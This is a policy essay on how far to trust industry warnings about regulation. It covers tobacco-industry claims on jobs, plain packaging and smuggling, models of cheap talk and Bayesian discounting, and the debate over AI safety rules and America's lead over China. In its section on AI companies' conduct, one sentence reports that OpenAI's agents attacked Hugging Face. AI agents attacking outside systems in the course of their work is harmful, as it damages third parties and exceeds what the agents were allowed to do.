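Tobacco companies also said that any fall in smoking would destroy jobs. The economist Kenneth Warner and his colleagues tested this claim in *Employment Implications of Declining Tobacco Product Sales for the Regional Economies of the United States* (1996), using a model of the American economy. The industry's estimates counted everyone whose work depended on tobacco but ignored what smokers who quit would do with the money they saved. Warner and his colleagues assumed that these people would spend it on other things, which would create jobs in other industries. In the model, the tobacco-growing states of the Southeast lost jobs, the other regions gained them, and the country as a whole had no net loss.

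The gains would do little for a tobacco farmer in Kentucky. The result also applies only when people smoke less. If a British factory that makes cigarettes for Asia moves there, British smokers have no extra money to spend, so nothing in Warner's model offsets the loss.

### Plain packs and the black market

In December 2012 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for cigarettes, which meant drab packs with large health warnings and the brand name in a standard font. Tobacco companies had predicted that criminals would take over the market. Parry (2011), in *Big tobacco threatens to slash prices in Australia*, quotes David Crow, head of British American Tobacco's (BAT's) Australian business, as saying counterfeiters would "have a field day". Crow thought prices might eventually halve and more people would smoke. In BAT's *New Deloitte report reveals that packaging laws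 have not directly reduced smoking*, a company spokesman gave the reasoning: "The plainer the pack, the simpler it is to counterfeit."

The companies supported the warning with a report they had commissioned from Deloitte, which said that 15.9% of Australia's tobacco was already illicit. Crikey's *Tobacco boss's struggle with arithmetic* (2011) reports that Crow defended it to a parliamentary committee as "robust research". But Quit Victoria, an anti-smoking group, argued in *Illicit trade of tobacco in Australia* (2011) that Deloitte had misread its survey data and greatly overestimated the illicit market.

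Studies have not found the predicted increase in illicit tobacco. Cancer Council Victoria's *Industry opposition* lists four Australian studies that compared its availability or use before and after the law and found no significant increase. The charity's staff carried out the studies, and charities that campaign against smoking also have an interest in the result, but later evidence from Europe agrees. *Introduction of standardised packaging and availability of illicit cigarettes* compared survey data from countries with and without plain packs between 2015 and 2018, and found no sign that plain packs had made black-market cigarettes easier to get.

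*No Change in Illicit Tobacco Use Following the Introduction of Standardised Packaging* (Jones, Best and Moodie, 2025) followed British smokers for longer. In 2016, before plain packs, 13.2% said they had recently bought tobacco that might be illicit, compared with about 11% in 2022. Buyers mostly chose it because it was cheap, and few said they liked the look of the packs. About half of the original participants had dropped out by 2022, but the results were similar among those who answered every survey.

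The industry kept making the claim. According to Retailbiz, BAT later said that plain packs and two large tax rises had made Australia's black market grow by 30% in two years. It put the illicit share at 14.5%, which was lower than the share the companies had advertised before the law, though the estimates may not be comparable. KPMG, the accounting firm which produced the industry's newer figures, told a British minister in 2014 that others had "somewhat misrepresented" one of its reports by using it to blame plain packs.

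### The evidence that companies gave Britain

When Britain consulted the public on plain packs in 2012, the four biggest tobacco companies submitted 1,521 pages. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) checked parts of the submissions from BAT and Japan Tobacco against the studies they cited, and found 28 misleading quotations in 15 pages by BAT and 13 in 26 pages by Japan Tobacco.

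BAT, for example, wrote that none of the main reasons people gave in a survey for quitting smoking involved packaging, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer. Japan Tobacco quoted a review as finding that the overall pattern was "mixed", but left out the rest of the sentence, which said the findings tended to support plain packs. Such tricks are hard to catch. One experienced researcher needed 26 working days to get through 105 pages, and a ministry has thousands to read.

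Ulucanlar and colleagues examined only the argument that plain packs would not reduce smoking. A companion study, *It will harm business and increase illicit trade* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014), covered the economic warnings. Of the 74 pieces of evidence the researchers could obtain, 35 came from people or groups with financial links to the industry, and the companies disclosed only three of those links. Japan Tobacco cited two professors who thought plain packs would worsen illicit trade, but did not mention that it had commissioned their report. None of the independent, peer-reviewed evidence supported the companies' case.

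### Australia's black market since 2019

The warning about taxes has held up much better. Australia raised tobacco duty by an extra 12.5% every year from 2013 to 2020, with further increases from 2023. By early 2025 the duty on a pack of 20 was about A$28, and a smuggler who avoids it can undercut any legal shop.

Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026) reports that 34% of current smokers in the government's latest household survey said they had recently used illicit tobacco, up from 10% in 2019. Estimates of the illicit share of all tobacco are higher. This may be because smokers hide illegal purchases from surveys, or because those who buy illicit tobacco smoke more.

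The opposition parties collected several official estimates in the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco's *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*.

| Official source | Period | Illicit share of tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office | 2023–24 | About 25% |
| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner | 2024–25 | 50–60% |
| Bureau of Statistics | Comparable to the commissioner's | 69% |

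Most of the rise from 25% to 69% is not one year's growth, since the tax office warned that its method might miss much of the market. But all the recent figures are far above anything the companies claimed in 2011. The commissioner put the unpaid duty for 2024–25 at A$7.7 billion to A$11.8 billion. Border officials said they "can't seize this problem away", even though they seized more than 2.5 billion cigarettes that year.

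Australians disagree about how much of this is due to high taxes. Crosby (2026), in *The tax that built a black market*, blames the duty for organised crime and arson in shopping streets, and criticises the federal government for refusing to cut it. Watts (2026), in *Big Tobacco using organised crime boom to undermine public health*, replies that the industry is exploiting the black market to attack health policy in general, which could be true even if Crosby is right about the duty.

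Better enforcement helps. Legal cigarette sales in Queensland rose by 55% after the state toughened its laws, according to The Queenslander's *Legal cigarette sales soar after black market crackdown* (2026). But if the black market there was as big as the national estimate, only 31% of sales were legal before the crackdown. If people went on buying the same amount of tobacco, a 55% rise would bring the legal share to 48%, and more than half of the market would still be illicit.

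High taxes do not always have this result. In Britain, which also taxes cigarettes heavily, the official estimate of the illicit share fell from 21.7% in 2005–06 to 16.6% in 2019–20, as Jones and colleagues note. The companies were at least partly right about taxes, because high duty makes smuggling profitable, but how far smuggling spreads also depends on the chance of being caught. Australia seems to have raised the profit without raising the risk enough.

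They were wrong that more people would smoke. Daily smoking fell from 8.3% of Australians aged 14 and over in 2022–23 to 5.6% in 2025, while the black market grew. Anyone arguing for lower duty has to weigh lost revenue and organised crime against the risk that cheaper legal cigarettes would slow that decline.

### Manufacturers who supplied the smugglers

In the 1990s, some of the companies that complained about smuggling were also supplying the smugglers. As Canada raised its tobacco taxes, manufacturers exported untaxed cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers carried them back. The competition from abroad therefore consisted largely of Canadian brands. In 1994 the government lowered tobacco taxes to undercut the smugglers, as the industry had wanted.

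The legal cases took much longer. In 2008 BAT's subsidiary Imperial Tobacco Canada and its competitor Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to helping people sell or possess untaxed tobacco. Their fines and civil settlements totaled up to C$1.15 billion. In 2010 JTI-Macdonald and a company linked to R. J. Reynolds also pleaded guilty and had to pay C$550 million.

In Europe the four biggest companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Philip Morris agreed in 2004 to pay the EU and its members $1.25 billion over 12 years. Japan Tobacco agreed to pay $400 million in 2007, and in 2010 BAT agreed to pay $200 million and Imperial $300 million. All four promised tighter control over where their cigarettes went.

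Imperial's exports show why governments were suspicious. TobaccoTactics' *Imperial and Gallaher Involvement in Tobacco Smuggling* cites leaked 1999 customs figures showing that the company was on course to ship about five billion cigarettes to Cyprus in a year, or thousands for every Cypriot. In 2000, British customs reported that more than half of the cigarettes it seized were Imperial brands. This doesn't prove that Imperial knew where its cigarettes would end up, but a company that watched its sales closely had good reason to ask where they were going.

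When cigarette manufacturers warn that taxes cause smuggling, their own conduct can help make the warning come true. These cases are weak evidence about who supplies smuggled cigarettes to Australia today, but they show that governments can respond to such warnings by holding manufacturers responsible for where their exports go, not only by lowering taxes.

### How BAT changed the way Europe makes rules

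BAT also tried to influence how European officials would judge every future rule. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) draws on nearly 6,800 internal tobacco industry documents, most of them from BAT, and 16 interviews. In the mid-1990s, BAT decided to campaign for a legal requirement that the EU weigh the costs and benefits of its laws and formally assess the risks, hoping this would block bans on tobacco advertising and on smoking in public.

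A consultancy advised BAT to work through a "front" organisation and recruit other big names. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, which set up a forum on risk for BAT and its allies. Chemical, drug and oil companies joined the campaign. In 1997 governments added a protocol to the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam. It required the Commission to consult widely and to keep the burdens on businesses and others as small as possible and in proportion to a law's aims. An internal BAT document called this an "important victory".

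BAT may have claimed too much credit, since Europe's main employers' group and some governments already supported cost–benefit analysis in 1995. Estimating what a rule will cost is reasonable, but companies hold most of the information about costs, and a year's compliance spending is easier to quantify than cancers prevented years later. A duty to count costs therefore gives extra weight to industry forecasts, which have usually been too high.

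Smith and colleagues found that tobacco companies had used the new procedures to delay European tobacco laws but apparently had not stopped or seriously weakened them. Chemical companies had more success, using impact assessments to delay and weaken REACH with help from Arthur D. Little, which had also worked for tobacco companies.

The documents reveal what BAT wanted from cost–benefit analysis, but not whether its executives believed their own forecasts about Southampton.

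### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's export limits would close Southampton, cost up to 10,000 British jobs and move production outside the EU | Partly true | The factory closed and some production went to Asia, but mainly for other reasons, and BAT's two British closures cost about 1,000 factory jobs |
| Plain packs would cause a flood of illicit tobacco | False | Studies in Australia, Britain and the wider EU found no increase |
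| Plain packs would lead more Australians to smoke | False | Daily smoking fell to a record low |
| High taxes would hand Australia's market to smugglers | Partly true, perhaps true | Illicit sellers now have half the market or more, but weak enforcement shares the blame |

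## How far to discount a claim from an interested source

British American Tobacco (BAT) stood to gain from warning that export limits would cost jobs at Southampton, whether or not it believed the warning. The factory did later close, so anyone who dismissed the warning because of its source would have missed a real risk. Legislators need to give claims from interested sources less weight without assuming they are false.

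### Why some claims carry little information

A claim is informative only when the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. If a trade association calls every proposed rule ruinous, a legislator learns nothing about the latest rule when the association calls it ruinous too.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model, in which a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that communication is generally more informative when the two sides want similar things.

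Suppose a rule will cost an industry anything from nothing to $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the industry knows the figure. The regulator wants to grant relief equal to the true cost. The industry always wants $10 million more than its true cost, so the regulator can't trust an exact figure. But the industry can honestly say "under $30 million" or "over $30 million". The regulator then grants the average for that range, $15 million or $65 million. If the true cost is $20 million, the industry wants $30 million of relief. The $15 million it gets by telling the truth is closer to $30 million than the $65 million it would get by lying, so it has no reason to lie.

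If the industry wanted only $1 million extra, it could credibly tell the regulator which of up to seven ranges the cost fell in. If it wanted $25 million extra or more, the regulator couldn't believe anything it said about the cost. The same is true of a company that wants a rule dropped regardless of what the rule would cost.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found the same tendency in practice. As the players' preferences moved apart, their messages became less informative.

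Claims that a listener can check are different. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of research on speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Listeners can learn something from such a speaker's refusal to share evidence. If a company says a rule will ruin it but refuses to show its accounts, a regulator can reasonably suspect that the accounts don't fully support the claim.

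### From a claim to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should change a listener's mind. In words, the probability that the harm is real, once industry has predicted it, is the share of all such predictions that industry makes when the harm is real. In symbols, H means that a rule would do serious competitive harm and W means that industry warns of it:

P(H given W) = P(W given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(W given H) × P(H) + P(W given not H) × P(not H)]

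P(H), the base rate, is 20% in this illustration, so 20 of every 100 such rules do serious harm. One industry warns about nearly every rule, and the other is more selective.

| | Habitual warner | Selective warner |
|---|---|---|
| Warns when the harm is real | 95% | 90% |
| Warns when it is not | 80% | 20% |
| Correct warnings per 100 rules | 19 | 18 |
| False warnings per 100 rules | 64 | 16 |
| Chance of harm after a warning | 19 ÷ 83 = 23% | 18 ÷ 34 = 53% |
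| Chance of harm after silence | 1 ÷ 17 = 6% | 2 ÷ 66 = 3% |

The habitual warner warns about slightly more of the harmful rules, but its warning raises the probability that a rule is harmful only from 20% to 23%, while the selective warner's raises it to 53%.

If an industry warned equally often whether or not the harm was real, its warning would leave the probability of harm at the base rate of 20%. The warning would not be evidence that the rule is harmless. Someone who draws that conclusion because lobbyists always warn of harm makes as large a mistake as someone who believes them. A 20% chance of serious harm may still justify a careful study or a slower phase-in.

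When a company fights almost every rule, its silence is far more informative than its complaints. If it accepts a rule, the chance that the rule will cause serious harm falls from 20% to 6%.

Repeating a warning adds less evidence than it seems to. Warnings from two selective industries would raise the probability that the claim is true to 84% if the industries had reached the same conclusion independently, but would leave it at 53% if both were quoting the same consultants. The German and European forecasts about REACH, the EU's chemicals law, were closer to the second case.

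### Where the base rate comes from

The 20% was an assumption, and the historical record gives only a rough replacement. The record includes 22 claims from the chemical, fossil fuel, finance and tobacco industries, seven of which were never tested. Of the other 15, two were true, seven were at least arguably partly true, and six were false. The share of tested claims that were true is therefore 13% if only fully true claims count, and 60% if partly true ones count too.

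Those claims are not a random sample either, because people remember and write about the famous ones. Simpson mentions researchers' concern that their colleagues prefer to study high-profile rules, spectacular forecasting errors and cases that support economists' favourite policies. Suppose industry makes 200 warnings and 40 come true, a rate of 20%. If campaigners write up 40 of the 160 false warnings but only four of the true ones, about 9% of the warnings in their collection will have come true. A historian who studied only towns that had lost their factories would instead overestimate how often such warnings come true.

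The available data also affect which cases researchers study. In 2005, the White House budget office chose its sample of rules based on which figures were available. Simpson suspected that the 18 rules in his test had been analyzed more carefully than most, because good figures existed from both before and after each rule. If so, forecasts in general are less accurate than his sample suggests.

The warning that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead is also untested, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. None of the 22 claims concerned a military adversary, so the base rate is a poor guide to AI arguments that do.

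### Discounting the size of a claim

A listener may believe that a rule will hurt an industry but doubt the industry's estimate of how much. Suppose a trade body says that a rule will cut exports by 10%. A listener might put the chance of any noticeable loss at 23%, and the likely size of that loss at 5%. The expected loss is then 23% of 5%, or 1.15% of exports. The two discounts must correct different errors. If the 23% is already the chance of losing the full 10%, halving the loss too would count the exaggeration twice.

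Halving an industry's cost forecast is a reasonable starting point, since eleven of the twelve forecasts in Hodges's study were more than double the later figure. Simpson cites two other studies that also support lowering industry forecasts. In one, by the Stockholm Environment Institute, the estimates that industry brought to negotiations were consistently too high. In the other, which covered 17 American fuel and vehicle rules, the EPA's forecasts of price rises were usually too high but tended to be closer to the actual rises than the industry's.

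These studies don't support a precise formula, because the samples are small and could be missing a few rules that cost far more than anyone forecast. Regulators' figures need a much smaller correction than industry's, if any. Dutch officials forecast that eight environmental programmes would cost slightly over €12 billion in total, only 13% more than the actual cost. An official figure may also be based on an industry estimate that the regulator has already reduced, in which case halving it again would discount it too much.

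The studies also measured money spent on compliance, but not how long a rule delays a new technology, which may matter most in a race. They therefore don't show whether an AI company's estimate of delay is about right or twice the actual delay.

### Signs that a claim is strategic

A listener can rarely observe how often a company would make a claim if the claim were false, but can look for behaviour that is more common among speakers who choose claims for their effect than among honest forecasters.

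- Private documents differ from public statements. BAT campaigned for better lawmaking in general, while its internal documents treated cost–benefit tests as a way to block tobacco rules.
- The speaker takes the opposite line in the rival country. The American oil industry complained that China was exempt from climate limits, while Exxon's head told an audience in Beijing that developing countries needed more fossil fuel.
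- The speaker rejects a remedy that would cure the stated problem. DuPont did better on this test, because it had complained about America acting alone and later backed a treaty.
- Conduct contradicts the claim. Canadian cigarette makers complained about smuggling while supplying the smugglers.

A statement against the source's own interest suggests sincerity, which is a reason to discount it less. BAT weakened its own threat to leave Britain when it said that many foreign customers paid extra for British-made cigarettes.

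None of these signs is conclusive. A company whose claim is true still hires lobbyists and plans a campaign. It may also reject a remedy because it doubts the remedy would work, as European steelmakers did when they asked to keep free permits alongside the border charge.

### What AI companies' conduct suggests

Researchers have read thousands of internal documents from tobacco companies but have far fewer from AI companies, so most of the evidence on AI comes from the companies' public conduct.

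Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. The jog is weak evidence that his warning was strategic, since someone can want to sell in a country and still fear its companies. The setting is stronger evidence, because the hearing was about Cambridge Analytica and foreign competition was a convenient change of subject.

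Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, so he had an interest in military spending. But congressional staff can check a spending figure, and they should do that before considering his motives.

Nvidia's claim that America wins by selling chips abroad is weak evidence, because Nvidia would profit from the sales whether or not the claim is true. Jensen Huang's admission that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China deserves more weight, because it helped the senators who wanted tighter controls.

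OpenAI's record is the most mixed. In 2025 it invoked China to support every request it made to the White House, but in 2026 it proposed rules for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on preemption (overriding state laws) than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would write such a proposal, but so might one that had not yet worked out the harder parts.

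Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to be on both sides of the debate. His company sells closed models but backs investment in open ones, and he told reporters that its researchers had helped shape a staff letter about slowing down.

OpenAI has also done things that are hard to explain as lobbying alone. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman put off selling shares to the public, citing safety work. The pause in training followed an embarrassing incident, so the company had other reasons for it. Altman's support for a deal between America and China on AI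 development is a better sign of sincerity, because someone using China only as an excuse would have little reason to want a deal that removed it. In September 2026 Fortune reported his remark that the two countries' leaders would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made such a deal.

The staff letter is testimony against interest on a larger scale. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many AI employees own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But signing a letter takes little sacrifice, and this one asked for tools that governments could use if necessary, which would not require anyone to give up anything at first.

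### Companies that ask for rules

A company can also ask for a rule for strategic reasons. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm can profit from a measure that makes its own product more expensive if the measure burdens competitors more. Cutting prices to drive out a competitor means losing money first, whereas raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives. A compulsory product standard may raise those costs at almost no expense to the dominant firm.

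Their model has one large firm and many small ones. The large firm gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output constant, then:

price rise = rise in small firms' costs × (s × e) ÷ (s × e + d)

Here s is the small firms' share of the market. When the price rises by 1%, the small firms expand output by e% and buyers cut their purchases by d%. If the small firms have half the market, e is 2 and d is 1, the fraction is one half. A rule that adds $2 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $1. If the rule adds only $0.50 to the large firm's cost per unit, the large firm earns an extra $0.50 on every unit.

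David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of this kind of plan since October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him calling it "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to serve itself. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. His reply did not address the charge about startups.

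Sacks made the charge more specific after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's objection that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A fixed cost is the same however much a company sells. A safety assessment that cost $5 million would take half the revenue of a startup earning $10 million a year, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concerns costs that rise with output. Fixed costs instead work mainly by driving small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting.

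The strength of the charge therefore depends on whom the rules cover. Sacks complained that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). But Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June proposal also limited coverage to companies with more than $500 million of AI revenue or more than $1 billion of spending on AI research. Under that condition, a startup would pay nothing directly. Amodei has said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. The rules could still protect Anthropic from medium-sized challengers, which would be large enough to be covered but have less revenue to absorb the cost.

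Sacks also says that regulation would handicap America against China, and the two complaints partly conflict. If half of the small firms' output in the example above came from foreign companies that escaped the rule, small firms' costs would rise by only $1 on average, the price would rise by $0.50, and the large firm would gain nothing. Similarly, Anthropic would be unlikely to capture the market through a rule that left Chinese models free to take its customers. Both complaints could be true only if they applied to different markets, for example if American customers avoided Chinese models and foreign customers did not.

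The theory fits Anthropic's support for chip export controls better. The controls deny Chinese competitors an essential input and cost Anthropic little or nothing. Amodei may be right that they protect democracies, but his company would have a reason to favour them even if he were wrong.

In September 2026 Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to prove their sincerity by slowing down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has done so to some extent. It gave outside evaluators access, postponed releases and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Parekh adds that Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted less than a quarter of the delay it wants for everyone. One would expect this from a company that sincerely fears losing ground to less careful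 competitors, but a company mainly seeking good publicity might do the same.

Anthropic may also benefit from its restraint. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but also that its responsible practices attract recruits. According to EconoTimes, the investment firm Wedbush expected his November proposals to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing needs. There was also a political motive. When four leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September, Congress was under pressure to act before an election, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that asking for limits may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

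For the same reason, agreement among the four companies is weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be. It is still some evidence, because the four are rivals and rarely agree.

Sacks has interests of his own. Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Elon Musk's xAI, which competes with Anthropic. His accusation deserves the same discount as Amodei's proposals.

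A source's motive for wanting a rule is weak evidence of whether the danger is real. DuPont expected to profit from the end of CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. Knowing a source's interests is more useful for examining the details of a proposal, such as who is exempt and who must pay.

### Whether it is a fallacy to judge a claim by its speaker

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is the *ad hominem* fallacy. Discounting a claim at all because its source has an interest in it might seem to be an example.

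How far to discount an interested source's claim depends on how much the listener must take on the source's word. Suppose a company argues that a rule would delay American models by 90 days, that Chinese models are 60 days behind, and that China would therefore move ahead. The conclusion follows from the two figures, whoever states them, so the listener should check the figures. If the company says only that its engineers expect the rule to set it back a year, the listener has to rely on the company's word, so its honesty and interests are relevant. Courts let lawyers question witnesses about their interests for the same reason.

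The discount shrinks as independent evidence comes in. Once researchers have measured what a rule costs, a company's motive for its forecast has no bearing on that figure, and it would be a fallacy to reject the figure because a lobbyist had predicted it.

Kahn's reply to Sacks avoids the fallacy. Sacks had said that a federal AI agency would put America at a disadvantage because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn answered that China already has stricter laws than America on data labelling and AI-generated content, and he did not mention Sacks's investments. His reply would be equally good if he owned shares in Anthropic. Sacks could fairly answer that labelling laws are not the same as safety tests for the most powerful models.

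## Testing the AI claim link by link

Kahn's reply about Chinese labelling laws addressed only one link, the claim that foreign rivals are not bound by similar rules. AI safety laws are so new that there is less evidence on the other four links than there was for chemicals or banks, but some of those links can already be checked.

### Cost in money and in months

The AI safety laws passed so far mainly make companies test their models, write down what they do and report accidents. None of the three laws below makes a leading developer wait for permission to release a model.

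| Law or proposal | Main duties for leading developers | Compulsory wait |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models, since August 2025 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | None |
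| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Testing, audits, evaluators inside companies | 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the writer Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the two state laws. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests on released models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% to the training cost. People who had worked at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise that to about 1%. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners were likely to want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

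Alexander thought America had about ten times as much computing power as China. If rules take 2% of it, the advantage falls to 9.8 times. He also reckoned that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years of progress, which allows a conversion into time:

time lost = 1 to 2 years × log₁₀(1 ÷ 0.98) = about 3 to 6 days

Even a rule that raised training costs by a quarter would cost only one to two months on this reckoning.

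The weakest part of the estimate is its treatment of delay. Alexander converted delay into a dollar cost based on what unnamed staff told him, but a company that has to wait 60 days can't recover that time by spending money. The percentage also depends on a huge training budget. For a company that spends $1 billion on training, $25 million of testing is 2.5% of the budget, before counting any delay. Alexander was also estimating the cost of the laws of 2025, and Amodei's proposal goes much further.

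A compulsory wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers keep working with the older model. What they lose is the extra speed that the new one would have given them:

days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

| New model makes research faster by a factor of | Days lost in a 90-day wait | Days lost per year, with two new models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 21 | 42 |
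| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 5 | 72 | 144 |

If America is seven months ahead and China does not slow down, the lead would run out in about five years under the assumptions in the first row and in about a year and a half under those in the last. So a wait that uses up little of the lead now could use up much more if AI takes over most of the research. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block a training run. Such a block has no fixed length, so nobody can calculate in advance how much of the lead it would use up.

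Abiri argues that good rules can make companies faster, but much of the evidence comes from other fields. The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. That shows a slow regulator can speed up, but it doesn't show that review is quicker than no review. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, but its questions were about digital assets.

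Inflated forecasts have appeared in AI too. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It assumed the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI. The researchers who had produced the 17% figure objected that it was an upper limit for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI systems. If those systems accounted for a tenth of AI spending, the Act would add at most 1.7% to the total.

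### What China's rules demand

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Baidu held back its chatbot for roughly six months while regulators finished the assessment, according to Abiri. Most leading models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. In this respect China is stricter than California or the EU, where a company can release a chatbot without prior government approval.

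But the Chinese assessments are largely about what a model says, particularly about politics. The rules cover services for the public, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without an assessment. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that China has no equivalent transparency requirements for how companies develop models. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, calls China's approach strategically lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

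Western laws can apply to Chinese models sold in the West, but many of those models fall below the laws' thresholds. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 × 10²⁴. Both were among China's best models of 2025, and both fall below California's threshold. Only Qwen3-Max exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

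Sacks was therefore wrong to suggest that China leaves its companies alone, but right that it does not impose the duties now under debate in America. The claim that China has no comparable rules is well supported for the proposals that cover AI inside a company, before any product exists.

### How far ahead America is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because some are in months and others in percentages. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a given American score. NIST, the American standards agency, ran nine tests on DeepSeek V4 and compared it with earlier American models. The percentages compare test scores on a given date. Business Today (2026) reports one from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence.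 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives the lowest recent figure from a Chinese source.

| Estimate | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4, 2026 | About 8 months |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May |
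| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |

The percentages are a poor measure of how close the race is. Bloomberg's 6% was a record low, yet it was more than twice Stanford's figure from three months earlier, because they used different measures. Abiri cites a gap on a mathematics test that shrank from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024, but when the best models answer almost every question correctly, weaker models can reach similar scores without being as capable.

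A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but its size depends on the method. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, and three months if measured from the one that scored just above. A straight line through the American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the gap six months. scaling01 prefers the line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* because companies release models in jumps.

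The gap also depends on which skill is tested. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at one kind of web programming. A week later the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. NIST warned that K3's result came from a single set of 41 tasks. If each task is pass or fail, chance could move the score by about 14 points either way, far less than the 44-point difference.

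### How capabilities spread

Since 2023, America has stayed roughly seven or eight months ahead of China. It has kept its lead but lost exclusive use of each particular ability within a year. These figures support a narrower conclusion than Abiri's, which is that AI leads do not last. Whether so short a lead is enough depends on what a country can do with an ability before anyone else has it.

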